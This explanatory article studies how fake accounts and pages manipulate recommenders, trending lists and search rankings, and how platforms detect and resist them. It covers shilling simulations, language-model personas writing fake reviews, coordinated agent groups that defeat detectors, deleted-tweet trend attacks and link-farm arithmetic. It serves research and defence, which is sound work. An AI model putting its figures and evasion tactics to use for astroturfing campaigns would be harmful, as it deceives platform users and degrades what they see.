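CoSimRec is mainly a simulation of that longer process. Li and colleagues start with users, items and histories from three public datasets: MIND (news clicks), MovieLens (film ratings) and LastFM (music listening). Each main experiment has 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, of which 40 are targets, and runs for 30 steps. At every step, the fleet acts on the targets and the recommender updates its records. Each user outside the fleet then gets a list of ten items, and a formula determines the chance that the user clicks, likes, comments or shares. The recommender also adds these responses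 to its records for the next step.

The main measure is exposure APR, short for algorithmic penetration rate:

exposure APR = list places filled by targets ÷ all list places shown to users outside the fleet

Each run with a fleet is matched with a run that has the same users, items and targets but no fleet. The lift is the share of list places that go to targets in the run with the fleet, minus the share in the matched run. This is close to the test of amplification set out at the start. Each user sees 300 list places over a run, so a lift of 0.10 means that 30 more of them went to targets. A random ranking would give targets about 12 of the 300 places, and subtracting the matched run removes that share from the result.

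Li and colleagues compared three simple rankings. The first is random, and the second ranks items by popularity, meaning accumulated activity. The third, which they call feedback ranking, combines popularity with the user's interests, freshness, quality and the reactions of similar users. The table gives the average lift over ten runs for a tightly coordinated fleet, whose accounts concentrate on the same targets in short periods.

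| Dataset | Random ranking | Popularity ranking | Feedback ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

The random column confirms that the fake profiles gain nothing when the ranking ignores reactions. The worst case was music ranked by popularity, where about 141 more of each user's 300 places went to the targets. Li and colleagues suggest this is because people play the same artists repeatedly, which keeps activity high for a long time, while news goes stale quickly, but they did not test this. Personalising the ranking did not reliably help, since feedback ranking did worse than popularity ranking on news and slightly worse on films.

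A looser fleet, which spread its actions across accounts and time, gained less. It also interacted with the targets only 552 times, compared with 1,120 for the coordinated fleet, so its smaller gain could be due to timing, volume or both.

Results for one system may not predict results for a similar one well. On the music data, basic matrix factorisation had a lift of 0.259, compared with 0.015 for a version trained to rank items in the right order. Both had low lifts on news and films.

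### How large the fleet has to be

Li and colleagues also ran a larger test of LightGCN with the feedback loop in place. They promoted nine films (three obscure, three moderately known and three popular) at fake-profile ratios from 5 to 30 percent. Each fake profile chose the promoted film and 20 popular films. The lift was essentially zero for all three groups up to 15 percent, and small and uneven at 20 percent, at 0.002 or less. At 25 percent it was about 0.035 for each group and positive in all 45 individual runs, and it stayed near that level at 30 percent. Profiles that chose only the promoted film had almost no effect at any ratio, because they created no path from real users to it.

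The 25 percent threshold suggests far more robustness than the MovieLens system had in 2004, when fakes equal to 1.3 percent of users were enough, but the two attacks were very different. Lam and Riedl's fakes had rated every film, and their algorithm consulted only 20 neighbours, so a few very similar fakes could take most of those places. The 25 percent threshold also comes from five runs per film with one kind of filler and one retraining schedule, and Li and colleagues say it does not generalise beyond those conditions.

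If a similar threshold held on a platform with 100 million users, an operator would need tens of millions of accounts to reach everyone. Reaching a small community within the platform might take far fewer, if the model learns that community's tastes mostly from its own members. CoSimRec did not test this directly, but it did vary audience size. When Li and colleagues raised the number of users from 200 to 500 and then 1,000 while keeping the fleet's budget fixed, the lift on the music data fell under both popularity and feedback ranking, because the same fake activity had to compete for many more places in users' lists. An operator whose resources grew with the audience would not face that decline.

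### Changing the ranking

Li and colleagues then changed the scores to see which penalties would reduce the targets' exposure. They tested each change with both popularity and feedback ranking on all three datasets, for six settings in total.

Penalising synchronised activity reduced exposure in all six. The penalty lowers the scores of items whose activity comes from accounts acting together in short bursts, which is how the fleet gains visibility. The size of the reduction varied, but the lower bound of every confidence interval was at least about 8 percent.

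Two other changes alter the mix of items on the list, one by increasing variety and the other by penalising items with similar meanings. Both often had no effect, and sometimes the targets' share rose. Li and colleagues explain that these rules can remove competing items without changing the targets' scores. A list can therefore look more varied while containing more of the fleet's content. This is a reason for caution about X's step that spreads out similar posts, though X's feed is a different kind and nobody outside the company has measured the step's effect on fleets.

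Reducing the weight of popularity gave very uneven results, since it also lowers items that are popular for honest reasons. A penalty for low credibility was the most effective single change, and together with the others it cut exposure by more than 98 percent in several feedback-ranking cases. But the simulator assigned credibility scores based on which items were actually targets, while a platform would have to estimate the scores. The effect of such a signal also depends heavily on how much weight it gets. When Li and colleagues added the simulator's risk scores to the ordinary feedback ranking, exposure fell by about half of the lift on news but only about a sixth of the lift on music.

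The synchrony penalty has a similar but less extreme problem. The simulation assumes that the system knows without error which activity is synchronised, whereas real platforms have to infer this from timing and behaviour, and they make mistakes. Fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency also act together, so Li and colleagues recommend slowing the spread of suspicious content or checking it further, rather than suppressing it automatically. The simulated fleet also kept to a fixed plan. A real operator that noticed the penalty could spread its accounts' actions over more time, and the experiments didn't measure how much reach it would lose by doing so.

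The other large limitation is how the users' responses are simulated. One formula determines how they respond to news, films and music, and it was not fitted to real people in the main experiments. Li and colleagues tried two alternatives on the news data. A click model trained on real logs raised the lift under feedback ranking from 0.085 to 0.102, although it predicted individual clicks only moderately well. When an OpenAI language model, gpt-5-nano, scored the responses of the most influential users, the lift was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. That run lasted only three steps, so the fleet may not have had time to build up activity. Exposure APR counts what the lists contained, so it is less sensitive to these choices than a measure of clicks would be, but the responses still affect it indirectly through later rankings.

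### Profiles generated by language models

CoSimRec's fleets follow fixed rules. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests an attack in which a language model plays each fake user. The system, Agent4SR, gives each fake user the personality of someone who would plausibly like the target item. GPT-4o-mini then chooses other items, rates them and writes reviews in character. The operator needs no access to the site's internal data.

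Gu and colleagues added fake profiles, equal to 5 percent of the number of real users, to three sets of Amazon ratings to promote ten randomly chosen products. The table gives the percentage of top-ten lists that included a promoted product when the recommender used a basic form of matrix factorisation. The segmented attack, which is meant to reach a particular group of users, here gave the highest rating to popular items and the lowest to random filler items.

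| Fake profiles | Books | Automotive | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Average | 6.9% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Bandwagon | 7.3% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Segmented | 18.9% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| Agent4SR | 18.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |

The language-model profiles beat the three classic attacks on every dataset, but the crude segmented attack matched the language-model profiles on books and beat them on pet supplies. Agent4SR led on all three datasets against a neural version of the recommender, but by smaller margins.

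The percentages are large partly because the datasets are very small. The book data had 3,441 users and about 12 ratings per book, and the attack added some 170 top ratings to its target. Real shops also have obscure products, but an attacker promoting an established one would have to outweigh many more genuine ratings. Users with little history were also easier to influence. The promoted products tended to appear in top-ten lists more often for the least active fifth of users than for users as a whole.

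Two other recommenders in the study also used the text of reviews. No attack got a target product into more than 2.7 percent of their lists, though Agent4SR usually did best. Agent4SR wrote features of the target into its reviews of other products. When Gu and colleagues turned off this review attack, Agent4SR was less successful on the book data in both systems. Recommenders that use language models to judge items have further weaknesses, since text can influence them directly.

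In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) retested Gu and colleagues' approach, which they call AgentSA, and compared it with a group of agents that coordinate with one another. For little-known films in a small MovieLens dataset, the target appeared in the top ten of 0.18 percent of test users with no attack, 0.62 percent with a bandwagon attack, 1.3 percent with AgentSA and 4.0 percent with the coordinated group. The group's advantage was large in relative terms and appeared on all the datasets. But even with the coordinated group, the target was missing from the top ten of 96 percent of test users, and closer to 98 or 99 percent on most of the other datasets.

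The two studies differ on how easily detectors can find language-model profiles. Gu and colleagues ran two detectors that examine ratings, and both did worse on Agent4SR than on any older attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran five detectors and measured them by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fakes that are flagged, where 1 is perfect. The detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on AgentSA's profiles, so they caught most of the fakes. The two that look for groups scored highest, at 0.91 or above. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since fakes generated from the same instructions choose overlapping items even if each one looks plausible alone. They had an interest in making the earlier method look detectable, but the explanation fits how AgentSA works, where each fake acts independently but follows the same instructions.

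Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, also found that older detectors did worst on profiles generated by language models, and that adding data on timing and network links improved detection. However, the scores they report are suspiciously similar across four very different datasets.

Against the coordinated group, the same five detectors had F1 scores of about 0.3 and accuracy between 33 and 40 percent, which is worse than chance. Detectors that had only lost the signal would not do that badly, so the agents had probably reversed some of the cues the detectors relied on. Retraining on examples of such groups might therefore recover much of the lost performance, at least until the agents changed their behaviour again.

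## Trending lists and manufactured bursts

A fake profile has to resemble real people to influence a system that learns from similar users, but not to influence a trending list, which depends mainly on how many posts mention a phrase and how suddenly they arrive. In February 2023, 200 fake accounts posted the same slogan within one minute, and it rose to first place on Twitter's list for Turkey and eighth place worldwide, as Elmas (2023) reports in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*. Operators had already been using the same method for more than seven years.

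### Scoring a burst

A trending list compares a topic's current activity with an expected level, usually estimated from its recent past. The large platforms keep their current formulas secret, so the score below is only a teaching model:

score = (observed − expected) ÷ √expected

The square root accounts for chance variation. If people post independently, a phrase that averages 20 mentions an hour will typically vary by 4 or 5, and one that averages 20,000 will vary by about 141. The score is how far activity exceeds its usual level, divided by this typical variation.

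Suppose the phrase gets 400 mentions in an hour, 380 more than expected. Its score is then 380 divided by 4.47, or about 85. The busy topic would need about 12,000 extra mentions (85 × 141) to match that. So 380 accounts posting once each can make the phrase look like a major event, while the same 380 posts would give the busy topic a score of only 2.7.

Twitter described the same principle in 2010, when users asked whether it had blocked #wikileaks from the list. The company answered that the conversation was not growing fast enough relative to its level on an average day. Nieman Lab (2011) reported a similar analysis of Occupy Wall Street by Gilad Lotan of SocialFlow, who found that the movement's steady growth had made it less likely to trend. #OccupyBoston had trended in many American cities, but never in Boston.

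In the model, a protest whose mentions grow by 20 percent a day from 100 reaches about 3,800 after 20 days. If the expected level is the previous day's count, the protest never scores above about 11, and a fleet can easily beat it with a tenth of the posts.

### Two published formulas

Mastodon, an open-source social network of independently run servers, uses the square of the teaching score, according to a copy of its code on Code Climate, a code-review site. Squaring does not change the order of the topics. Mastodon counts accounts instead of posts, so someone who uses a hashtag a hundred times in a day adds only one to the count. The expected level is the number of accounts that used the hashtag the day before, with a minimum of 1, and a hashtag needs at least five accounts to score.

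On Mastodon, a new tag used by five accounts would score (5 − 1)² ÷ 1 = 16. The score halves every four hours, and the tag drops out when its score falls below 1, so one small burst could keep it eligible for 16 hours. On a busy server, other tags would push it off the list. The code also leaves out tags that lack permission to trend, and administrators can see which tags nobody has reviewed yet. The rule for trending posts is looser because the code on Code Climate counts reposts plus favourites and fixes the expected level at 1, so a post has no usual level to exceed.

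Instagram published a different formula in 2015. It multiplies a hashtag's current share of all posts by the natural logarithm of (current share ÷ expected share), where the expected share is its highest share from the past week. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example, using counts instead of shares, which doesn't change the ranking.

| Topic | Expected | Observed | Teaching score | Instagram's 2015 formula |
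|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure phrase, 380 extra posts | 20 | 400 | 85 | 1,198 |
| Busy topic, 380 extra posts | 20,000 | 20,380 | 2.7 | 384 |
| Busy topic, 12,000 extra posts | 20,000 | 32,000 | 85 | 15,040 |

Under both formulas, a fleet needs fewer posts to trend on an obscure phrase, but the advantage is much smaller under Instagram's. To match a genuine surge of 12,000 posts on the busy topic, the operator would need about 3,000 posts on the obscure phrase under Instagram's formula, compared with 400 under the other. Instagram also ignored posts that failed its quality filters and treated a hashtag with no history as if it had three posts. The number of posts a fleet needs to trend therefore depends a good deal on the platform's formula, which outsiders usually can't see.

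### Smaller lists

A trending list that covers fewer people takes fewer posts to enter. Suppose a city has 1% of a country's users. A topic with 32,000 mentions nationally, against an expected 20,000, would have 320 in the city against an expected 200, so its score would fall from 85 to 8.5. The obscure phrase normally gets no mentions in the city. If the platform treats its expected level as 1, about 10 posts would match the topic's score, compared with 400 on the national list.

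By 2014 Twitter tailored trends to each user by default, based on location and the accounts the user followed, and offered location lists as an alternative. Tailoring should also make it easier for a fleet to get a topic trending, since each list draws on less activity. But the fleet's posts must count toward that list, and Twitter did not explain how it chose which posts counted. A fleet that nobody in the group follows might not affect the group's trends.

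### Topics that trended on deleted posts

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) is the fullest study of fake trends. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support. In these attacks, many accounts each posted one tweet containing the target phrase, usually within a minute or so of one another, and the operator deleted the tweets a few minutes later. The phrase still trended. Twitter refreshed its trending list every five minutes and evidently did not check whether the tweets behind a trend still existed.

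Deleting the tweets kept the public from seeing or reporting them, and researchers who collected data later found no trace of them. Many of the accounts belonged to real people whose passwords the operators had stolen, and deletion kept the owners from noticing. It also helped the client. Anyone who clicked on the new trend found few posts there, so a betting site could post first and appear at the top.

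The researchers found the method partly by giving a new account's login details to a free-follower scheme advertised through fake trends. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets, many of them containing phrases that were about to trend. The text was a string of random words from a Turkish word list, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", with the target phrase added.

They then searched a 1 percent sample of Twitter that the Internet Archive had saved, which includes a notice whenever someone deletes a tweet. Their classifier marked a trend as fake if it met two conditions:

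- At least four deleted word-list tweets in the sample mentioned it, which implies about 400 in reality.
- Its users had deleted more than 45 percent of the word-list tweets about it.

The classifier found 98.9 percent of the fakes and raised no false alarms when tested on 2019 trends that the researchers had labelled by hand and kept out of the training data. Between June 2015 and September 2019, it found 19,485 fake phrases and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. The total comes to 32,895 fake trends if each day a phrase trended is counted separately. These counts are lower bounds, because a 1 percent sample misses smaller attacks.

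In the summer of 2019, the researchers also recorded Twitter's trending lists every five minutes. On an average day, 47.5 percent of the phrases that reached Turkey's top five were fake, as were 26.7 percent of those in its top ten. The share was 19.7 percent in the worldwide top ten, the source of the study's headline figure of "at least 20%". All the worldwide fakes they identified were Turkish. They looked for the same pattern in other languages but could not confirm any cases, though Elmas later observed such attacks in Brazil and the United States.

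The fake tweets seem to have usually created trends rather than boosted phrases that were already rising. In 70.6 percent of the cases with exact times, the operators had deleted all their tweets before the phrase reached the list. In at least 90.6 percent, the deleted tweets made up half or more of all earlier discussion. The fake trends typically appeared about five minutes after the tweets, while other trends took a median of 63 minutes. Fake trends that reached the top ten also stayed on the list longer, for a median of 105 minutes compared with 60 for other trends.

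### What a place on the list was worth

Reaching the trending list did not guarantee an audience. Only the fake accounts tweeted a café's advertising hashtag, while a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election caught on after popular users adopted it. In September 2018, operators pushed the hashtag #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") onto the list, and it caused a national controversy. Several academic papers later treated it as a spontaneous public outburst because the tweets that had started it were gone.

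Elmas and colleagues could not measure how many people engaged with the trends. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) cites a causal estimate by Schlessinger and colleagues that trending only modestly increases the number of posts about a topic. The estimate leaves out people who read a slogan on the list but didn't post. Still, it suggests that the list mostly helps topics that real users want to take up, which fits the different outcomes for the café and the anti-Syrian hashtag.

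Clients evidently thought places on the trending list were worth buying. Among 6,566 fake phrases from 2019, the researchers classed 2,131 as illicit advertising, mostly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, often for jobs, and 802 were political. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, so the operators were probably selling a service. The price could be low, at about £150 according to a 2020 BBC News report on fake trends in Saudi Arabia that Elmas and colleagues cite.

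The attacks also needed few accounts. In 2022 Elmas collected the tweets about 72 fake trends as they appeared, and 11,091 of these tweets came from the attacks, or about 154 per trend. The earlier study put Twitter's active users in Turkey at 11.8 million, so about one account for every 77,000 users was enough to reach the trending list. In the simulations described earlier, fake profiles had to equal a quarter of a recommender's real users before they reliably gained exposure.

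### Twitter's response

Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019, with details of the accounts involved, and the company acknowledged that the attacks existed. After a second report in June 2020, it replied that it would pass the matter to the relevant team. The researchers heard of no progress after that, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

Twitter may have had a filter for some fake activity that it did not apply to its trending list. It gave outside developers a tweet volume for each trend, and the median was lower for fake trends (18,000) than for others (27,000), even though fake trends had more undeleted tweets in the sample. The researchers suggest that Twitter excluded bot-like accounts from these volumes.

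Twitter did remove accounts in bulk. In the 2023 follow-up, Elmas extended the data to the end of 2022 and counted 212,916 fake or hijacked accounts and 29,271 fake trends. Twitter had carried out at least six large purges since June 2018, but the operators soon replaced the accounts each time. The table shows the fake trends' share of Turkey's top five.

| Period | Average share of the top five |
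|---|---|
| June–September 2019 | 47% |
| 2020 | 21% |
| January–November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

The share fell to 10 percent after a purge of more than 10,000 accounts in October and November 2021. About half of that drop had reversed by the following November. Purges may not explain the drop in 2020, when Elmas found few suspensions. Twitter might have started blocking the attacks in some other way, or demand might have fallen during the pandemic lockdown. In early April 2023, a month before the Turkish election, the share ranged from 9 to 35 percent.

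How long an account lasted depended mostly on when Twitter next purged accounts. Many of the accounts that stopped in February 2019 had started only that month or the month before, while others survived the 2021 purge and kept going for another year. Of the 195,116 accounts that Elmas found in the 1 percent sample, 59 percent still existed in February 2023. That figure overstates how many the operators could still use, because some accounts had stopped taking part without being suspended, perhaps after Twitter locked them or forced a new login. An account's chance of removal was about 40 percent whether Elmas had detected it in one attack or in more than twenty, so Twitter apparently did not use repeated participation as a signal.

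The replacements were usually old accounts. Among those that still existed, 65 percent took part in their first attack more than a year after they were created. Operators, or the dealers who supplied them, seem to have kept a stock of ageing accounts, perhaps because Twitter trusted new ones less.

### Clues that fluent text removes

Word-list text, mass deletions, timing and the reuse of accounts gave these fleets away. Language models remove the text clue. Elmas and colleagues said operators had not used better text because generators were expensive and could not write short posts about a newly invented slogan, but neither is true any longer.

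Losing that clue alone would matter little, because the 2021 paper includes a second classifier that does not use the word list. It detects bursts of deleted tweets that contain no other hashtags, links or mentions, and it found 95.7 percent of the fake trends, again with no false alarms.

The larger problem is that fluent text also removes much of the reason to delete posts. Gibberish left up would have exposed the attack, but two hundred plausible and varied posts look like the start of a conversation, so an operator can leave them up. Operators using hijacked accounts still have to hide the posts from the owners, but this isn't necessary with AI personas. The researchers proposed counting deletions and heavily penalising trends that have many. That would have stopped the attacks of 2019, but it would do little against accounts that don't delete their posts.

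Detection based on timing holds up better. In the follow-up, Elmas tested a method that ignores content and looks only for unusual spikes in the number of tweets per minute. The scores below are test-set F1 scores for identifying attack tweets among all tweets about a trend.

| Method | All tweets about a trend | 1 percent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Word-list rules | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Timing only | 0.98 | 0.81 |

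With complete data, which a platform has, a method using only timing clearly beat the text rules. However, fake accounts had promoted every trend in that data. The test shows that the method can separate fake tweets from real ones within a fake trend, but not how often it would mistake a genuine burst, such as the reaction to a goal in a football final, for an attack.

Operators can also post more slowly, and the teaching score shows roughly how many more posts they would then need. Suppose a list scores each five-minute period separately and a new phrase has an expected level of 1. If 400 posts arrive in one period, the phrase scores 399. If they are spread evenly over an hour, each period has about 33 and the score is about 32, so the operator needs twelve times as many posts to get the original score. Spreading posts over an hour does not lower the score on a list that adds up several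 hours of activity, as Instagram's did to reduce random noise. Sudden attacks should do worse on such a list, and slow ones that look natural should do better.

Recent evidence from X suggests that bot operators have improved their text more than their timing. *TBTrackerX* (2025) examined "trigger bots", whose replies fit the surrounding conversation closely enough to evade detection. The bots still posted in bursts lasting 15 seconds to 5 minutes, went quiet after a campaign peaked, and shared controlling accounts.

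Account reuse is the hardest clue to remove because avoiding it takes so many accounts. At 154 accounts per trend, an operator who used each account only once would need more than 15,000 for a hundred trends. Reuse also shows up when the timing varies. Toya and colleagues studied a related tactic on X from April 2025 to March 2026, in which an account repeatedly reposts a post and undoes the repost, putting the post back into its followers' feeds each time. Their data covered 4.43 billion reposts of posts that X classed as Japanese and that had at least 1,000 reactions.

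Repeated reposting was rare, occurring in 0.2 percent of account-post pairs. But nearly 900,000 posts were reposted three or more times by a single account, and one account reposted the same post thousands of times. Most of the repeats came from a small group of habitual accounts. When several of these accounts reposted the same post, their timing ranged from bursts within minutes to a regular daily schedule, which a detector looking for one-minute spikes would miss. The accounts stood out because they repeatedly reposted the same posts as one another. Most of this group activity promoted posts in Chinese script, mainly commercial spam.

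Repeated reposting did not seem to help a post much. The post's later growth depended less on how often accounts reposted it than on how large an audience those accounts already had. Toya and colleagues think repeated reposting mainly shows a post to the same people again. Their study is observational and concerns feeds, so it can't show how many of X's trends are fake today.

### Changes to trending features

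Both the deletion attack and repeated reposting work when a platform keeps counting an action after the user undoes it. Elmas and colleagues note that Reddit is probably resistant to both because it ranks threads by their current votes. Counting accounts instead of posts, as Mastodon does, would stop repeats from adding weight. Neither approach would affect several hundred separate accounts that each post once and leave the post up.

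YouTube went further and removed its Trending page on July 21, 2025, ten years after launching it, replacing the single list with charts for particular categories. Li reports in *YouTube removing the Trending page in favor of Charts, recommendations* (9to5Google) that the first charts cover music videos, podcasts and film trailers, and that YouTube expects most people to find popular videos through personalised recommendations. The company said visits to the page had fallen significantly over five years. A representative told Tubefilter (2025) that a single list had suited a time when everyone talked about the same viral videos, while trends now come from many separate groups of fans. YouTube did not give manipulation as a reason for the change.

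Whatever its purpose, the change affects fleets because operators can no longer reach everyone through a single page. Category charts cover fewer videos, so entering one might take less fake activity, depending on how YouTube filters it. Personalised recommendations require operators to influence each audience separately, and they make fake popularity harder for outsiders to measure. Elmas and colleagues could count fake trends because Twitter's national and worldwide lists were public, but they could not study the tailored lists.

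## Link farms and the search engines' response

YouTube could remove its Trending page, but a search engine has to rank pages. Search engines have dealt with fake communities for longer than social platforms have, and researchers have worked out much of the math behind both link farms and the search engines' defenses against them.

The earliest search engines ranked a page mostly by its own text, for example by how often it contained the words of the query. In *CS246*, the slides for a Stanford course, Leskovec and Ghashami (2023) imagine a shirt seller who wants to attract people searching for films. The seller adds the word "movie" to the page a thousand times in the same colour as the background, so the search engine counts it but people don't notice it. Google made this trick much less useful by relying on other people's pages. It used the words in and around the links to a page to describe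 that page, and estimated the page's importance with PageRank, a score computed from the links themselves.

Operators responded with *link farms*, sets of web pages built to link to a target page and raise its search rank. A link farm is a synthetic community of pages instead of accounts.

### How PageRank works

In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, Page, Brin and colleagues (1998) treated a link like an academic citation, but gave more weight to links from important pages. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. In one example, page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The ranks settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A has only one incoming link and C has two, but they rank equally because C links only to A and so passes on its whole rank.

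This simple version has a flaw. Two pages that link only to each other would collect rank from outside and never pass any on. The full formula therefore adds a second term:

rank of a page = c × Σ (rank of each page that links to it ÷ number of links on that page) + (1 − c) ÷ N

N is the number of pages on the web, and c, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. The formula describes a surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. The ranks of all pages add up to 1, so the average is 1/N.

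The second term gives a little rank to every page, even one that nobody links to. Page and colleagues wrote that this version gives pages value "simply because they exist". It also benefits anyone who can easily create many pages, and they warned that a simple program could create huge numbers of them.

### What a farm of k pages gains

Suppose an operator owns a target page and k farm pages. Every farm page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Links from pages outside the farm also bring the target an amount of rank L. If T is the target's rank and B is the rank of each farm page, then:

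B = c × T ÷ k + (1 − c) ÷ N

T = L + c × k × B + (1 − c) ÷ N

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for T gives:

T = [L + (1 − c)(1 + ck) ÷ N] ÷ (1 − c²)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, reach the same formula and prove that no other arrangement of the same pages can give the target a higher rank.

At c = 0.85, the farm multiplies the rank the target gets from outside links by 1 ÷ (1 − c²), or about 3.6. A surfer who reaches the target returns after two clicks with probability c², after four clicks with probability c⁴, and so on, for an average of about 3.6 visits, counting the first. Each farm page adds c ÷ (1 + c) ÷ N, or about 0.46/N, to the target's rank.

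By PageRank's formula, a farm of 1,000 pages with no outside links gives its target about 460 times the rank of an average page. In July 1996 the highest-ranked page in Page and colleagues' data, a download page for the Netscape browser, had about 11,600 times the average. A farm of about 25,000 pages could have matched it. A page also had to match the query, and Google used other factors besides PageRank, so a farm could not rank first in every search.

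### Farms that cooperate

Farm owners can gain more by working together. For example, two owners with farms of 1,000 pages each, working alone, each give their target page a rank 460 times the average page's. If every farm page links to both targets, each target gets the average of the two original scores, so neither gains. If the targets instead link to each other and drop their links back to the farm pages, both rise to 851 times the average. The total rank of the two farms is the same in every arrangement, but the targets no longer pass some of it to farm pages, which don't need to rank well.

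With more than two farms, the arrangement of links among the targets matters. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compare ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages. Their formulas give these approximate ranks for the smallest and largest:

| Farm | Working alone | Targets linked in a ring | Every target linked to every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pages | 460 | 3,580 | 4,150 |
| 10,000 pages | 4,600 | 4,320 | 5,200 |

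The smallest farm's target gains about ninefold when every target links to every other. The largest farm loses by joining a ring, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that its owner might leave or charge the others for staying.

Such structures have recognisable features. Programs generate most large farms, so thousands of pages may have exactly the same number of links, which is rare on the rest of the web. The targets in an alliance also have close to 1 ÷ (1 − c) times the rank they receive from other pages, or about 6.7 times, and a search engine can calculate that ratio for any group. However, bloggers who often link to one another can produce a high ratio too, and skilled operators avoid the obvious patterns by building irregular farms, which lose only a little rank.

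### Starting from trusted sites

A search engine can also make farms unprofitable without finding them. The 0.46/N that each farm page contributes comes entirely from the surfer's random jumps. If the surfer could jump only to pages that someone had checked, a farm page would have no PageRank of its own to pass on.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a ranking in which people choose a small set of reputable seed sites and the algorithm computes PageRank with every jump landing on a seed. Each page divides its trust among the pages it links to, and the trust shrinks by the factor c at each step. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

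For the farm, the (1 − c) ÷ N terms disappear from both equations:

B = c × T ÷ k

T = L + c × k × B = L + c²T

T = L ÷ (1 − c²)

The farm's size, k, no longer appears in the formula. L now includes only rank that started at a trusted seed and reached the target through links from outside the farm. The table assumes that outside links bring in 10 times the average page's rank under both methods.

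| Farm pages | PageRank | TrustRank | Share of PageRank lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 36 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 496 | 36 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 45,983 | 36 | 99.9% |

Under TrustRank, an operator who obtains one good outside link can still multiply that link's value by 3.6 with a farm of one page, but gains nothing from building another 99,999 pages.

The share in the last column, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call a page's *spam mass*, can also identify farms. About 95 percent of the roughly 25,000 sites they flagged this way were targets of very large farms.

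### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, grouping several billion pages into 31 million sites. To find good starting points, or seeds, they ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites that lead a surfer to many others. Spam was common at the top of this list, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers dropped sites that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest by hand, and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university, company or government body.

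To measure the results, they sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5 percent of the total rank. The first bucket had 86 sites, and the last had 5 million. They examined 50 random sites from each bucket. Of the 1,000 sites, they could classify 748, and 135 of those were spam.

Spam made up almost 20 percent of the second PageRank bucket and half of the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell by seven buckets on average, while most good sites kept their places. The figures are rough because each percentage comes from at most 50 sites and one of the researchers decided which sites were spam, but the difference in the top buckets is still large.

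TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten buckets, 86 percent of the accepted sites in the sample would have been good, but the search engine would have rejected 45 percent of all the good sites.

### How trust leaks, and whom it misses

Once farm size stops mattering, operators try to get links from already trusted sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers posting links on unmoderated message boards. Others set up a "honey pot", a useful resource such as a copy of software documentation, which attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam.

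Operators can also buy links. In 1998, Page and colleagues considered a PageRank with chosen starting pages "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", because buying links on important sites costs money. The cost did not deter enough buyers, and Google's current policies list buying or selling links for ranking purposes as the first example of link spam.

Operators may also take over a trusted site. Wu, Goel and Davison point out in *Topical TrustRank* that a seed site's domain name can expire and pass to a spammer. Google now also prohibits this, and gives the example of casino content on a site that used to belong to an elementary school.

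TrustRank also scores some honest sites unfairly. In the AltaVista data, 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so their trust was zero, whether they were spam or just new. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem because ordinary PageRank also puts such sites at the bottom.

TrustRank also favors subjects with many seeds. Wu and colleagues found that a few well-represented subjects, including games and reference, dominated the top 50 pages by TrustRank. A spammer who got a link from one page in a popular subject could therefore outrank good pages in a neglected one. When they computed trust separately for each subject and combined the scores, they removed up to 43 percent of the spam that TrustRank had left among the top sites.

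Low trust is weak evidence that a page is spam, since it may only mean that no trusted seed page is nearby. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) tested TrustRank as a detector on a standard collection of British websites. When the threshold was set to catch 80 percent of the spam, only 30 percent of the flagged pages were spam. With Fercoq's own method, MaxRank, 87 percent were. MaxRank starts from known spam as well as trusted pages and chooses which links the ranking should ignore, with a small penalty for each link ignored. A search engine with only trusted seeds can therefore keep most spam out of the top results, but it shouldn't penalize every low-ranked page.

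### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Google publishes its spam policies but not its current ranking formula. The policy most relevant to AI-generated communities prohibits *scaled content abuse*, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users, "no matter how it's created". Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users and spreading pages over several sites to hide the scale. The policies therefore allow AI-written text but prohibit using it for this kind of abuse. They also prohibit attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google's search results.

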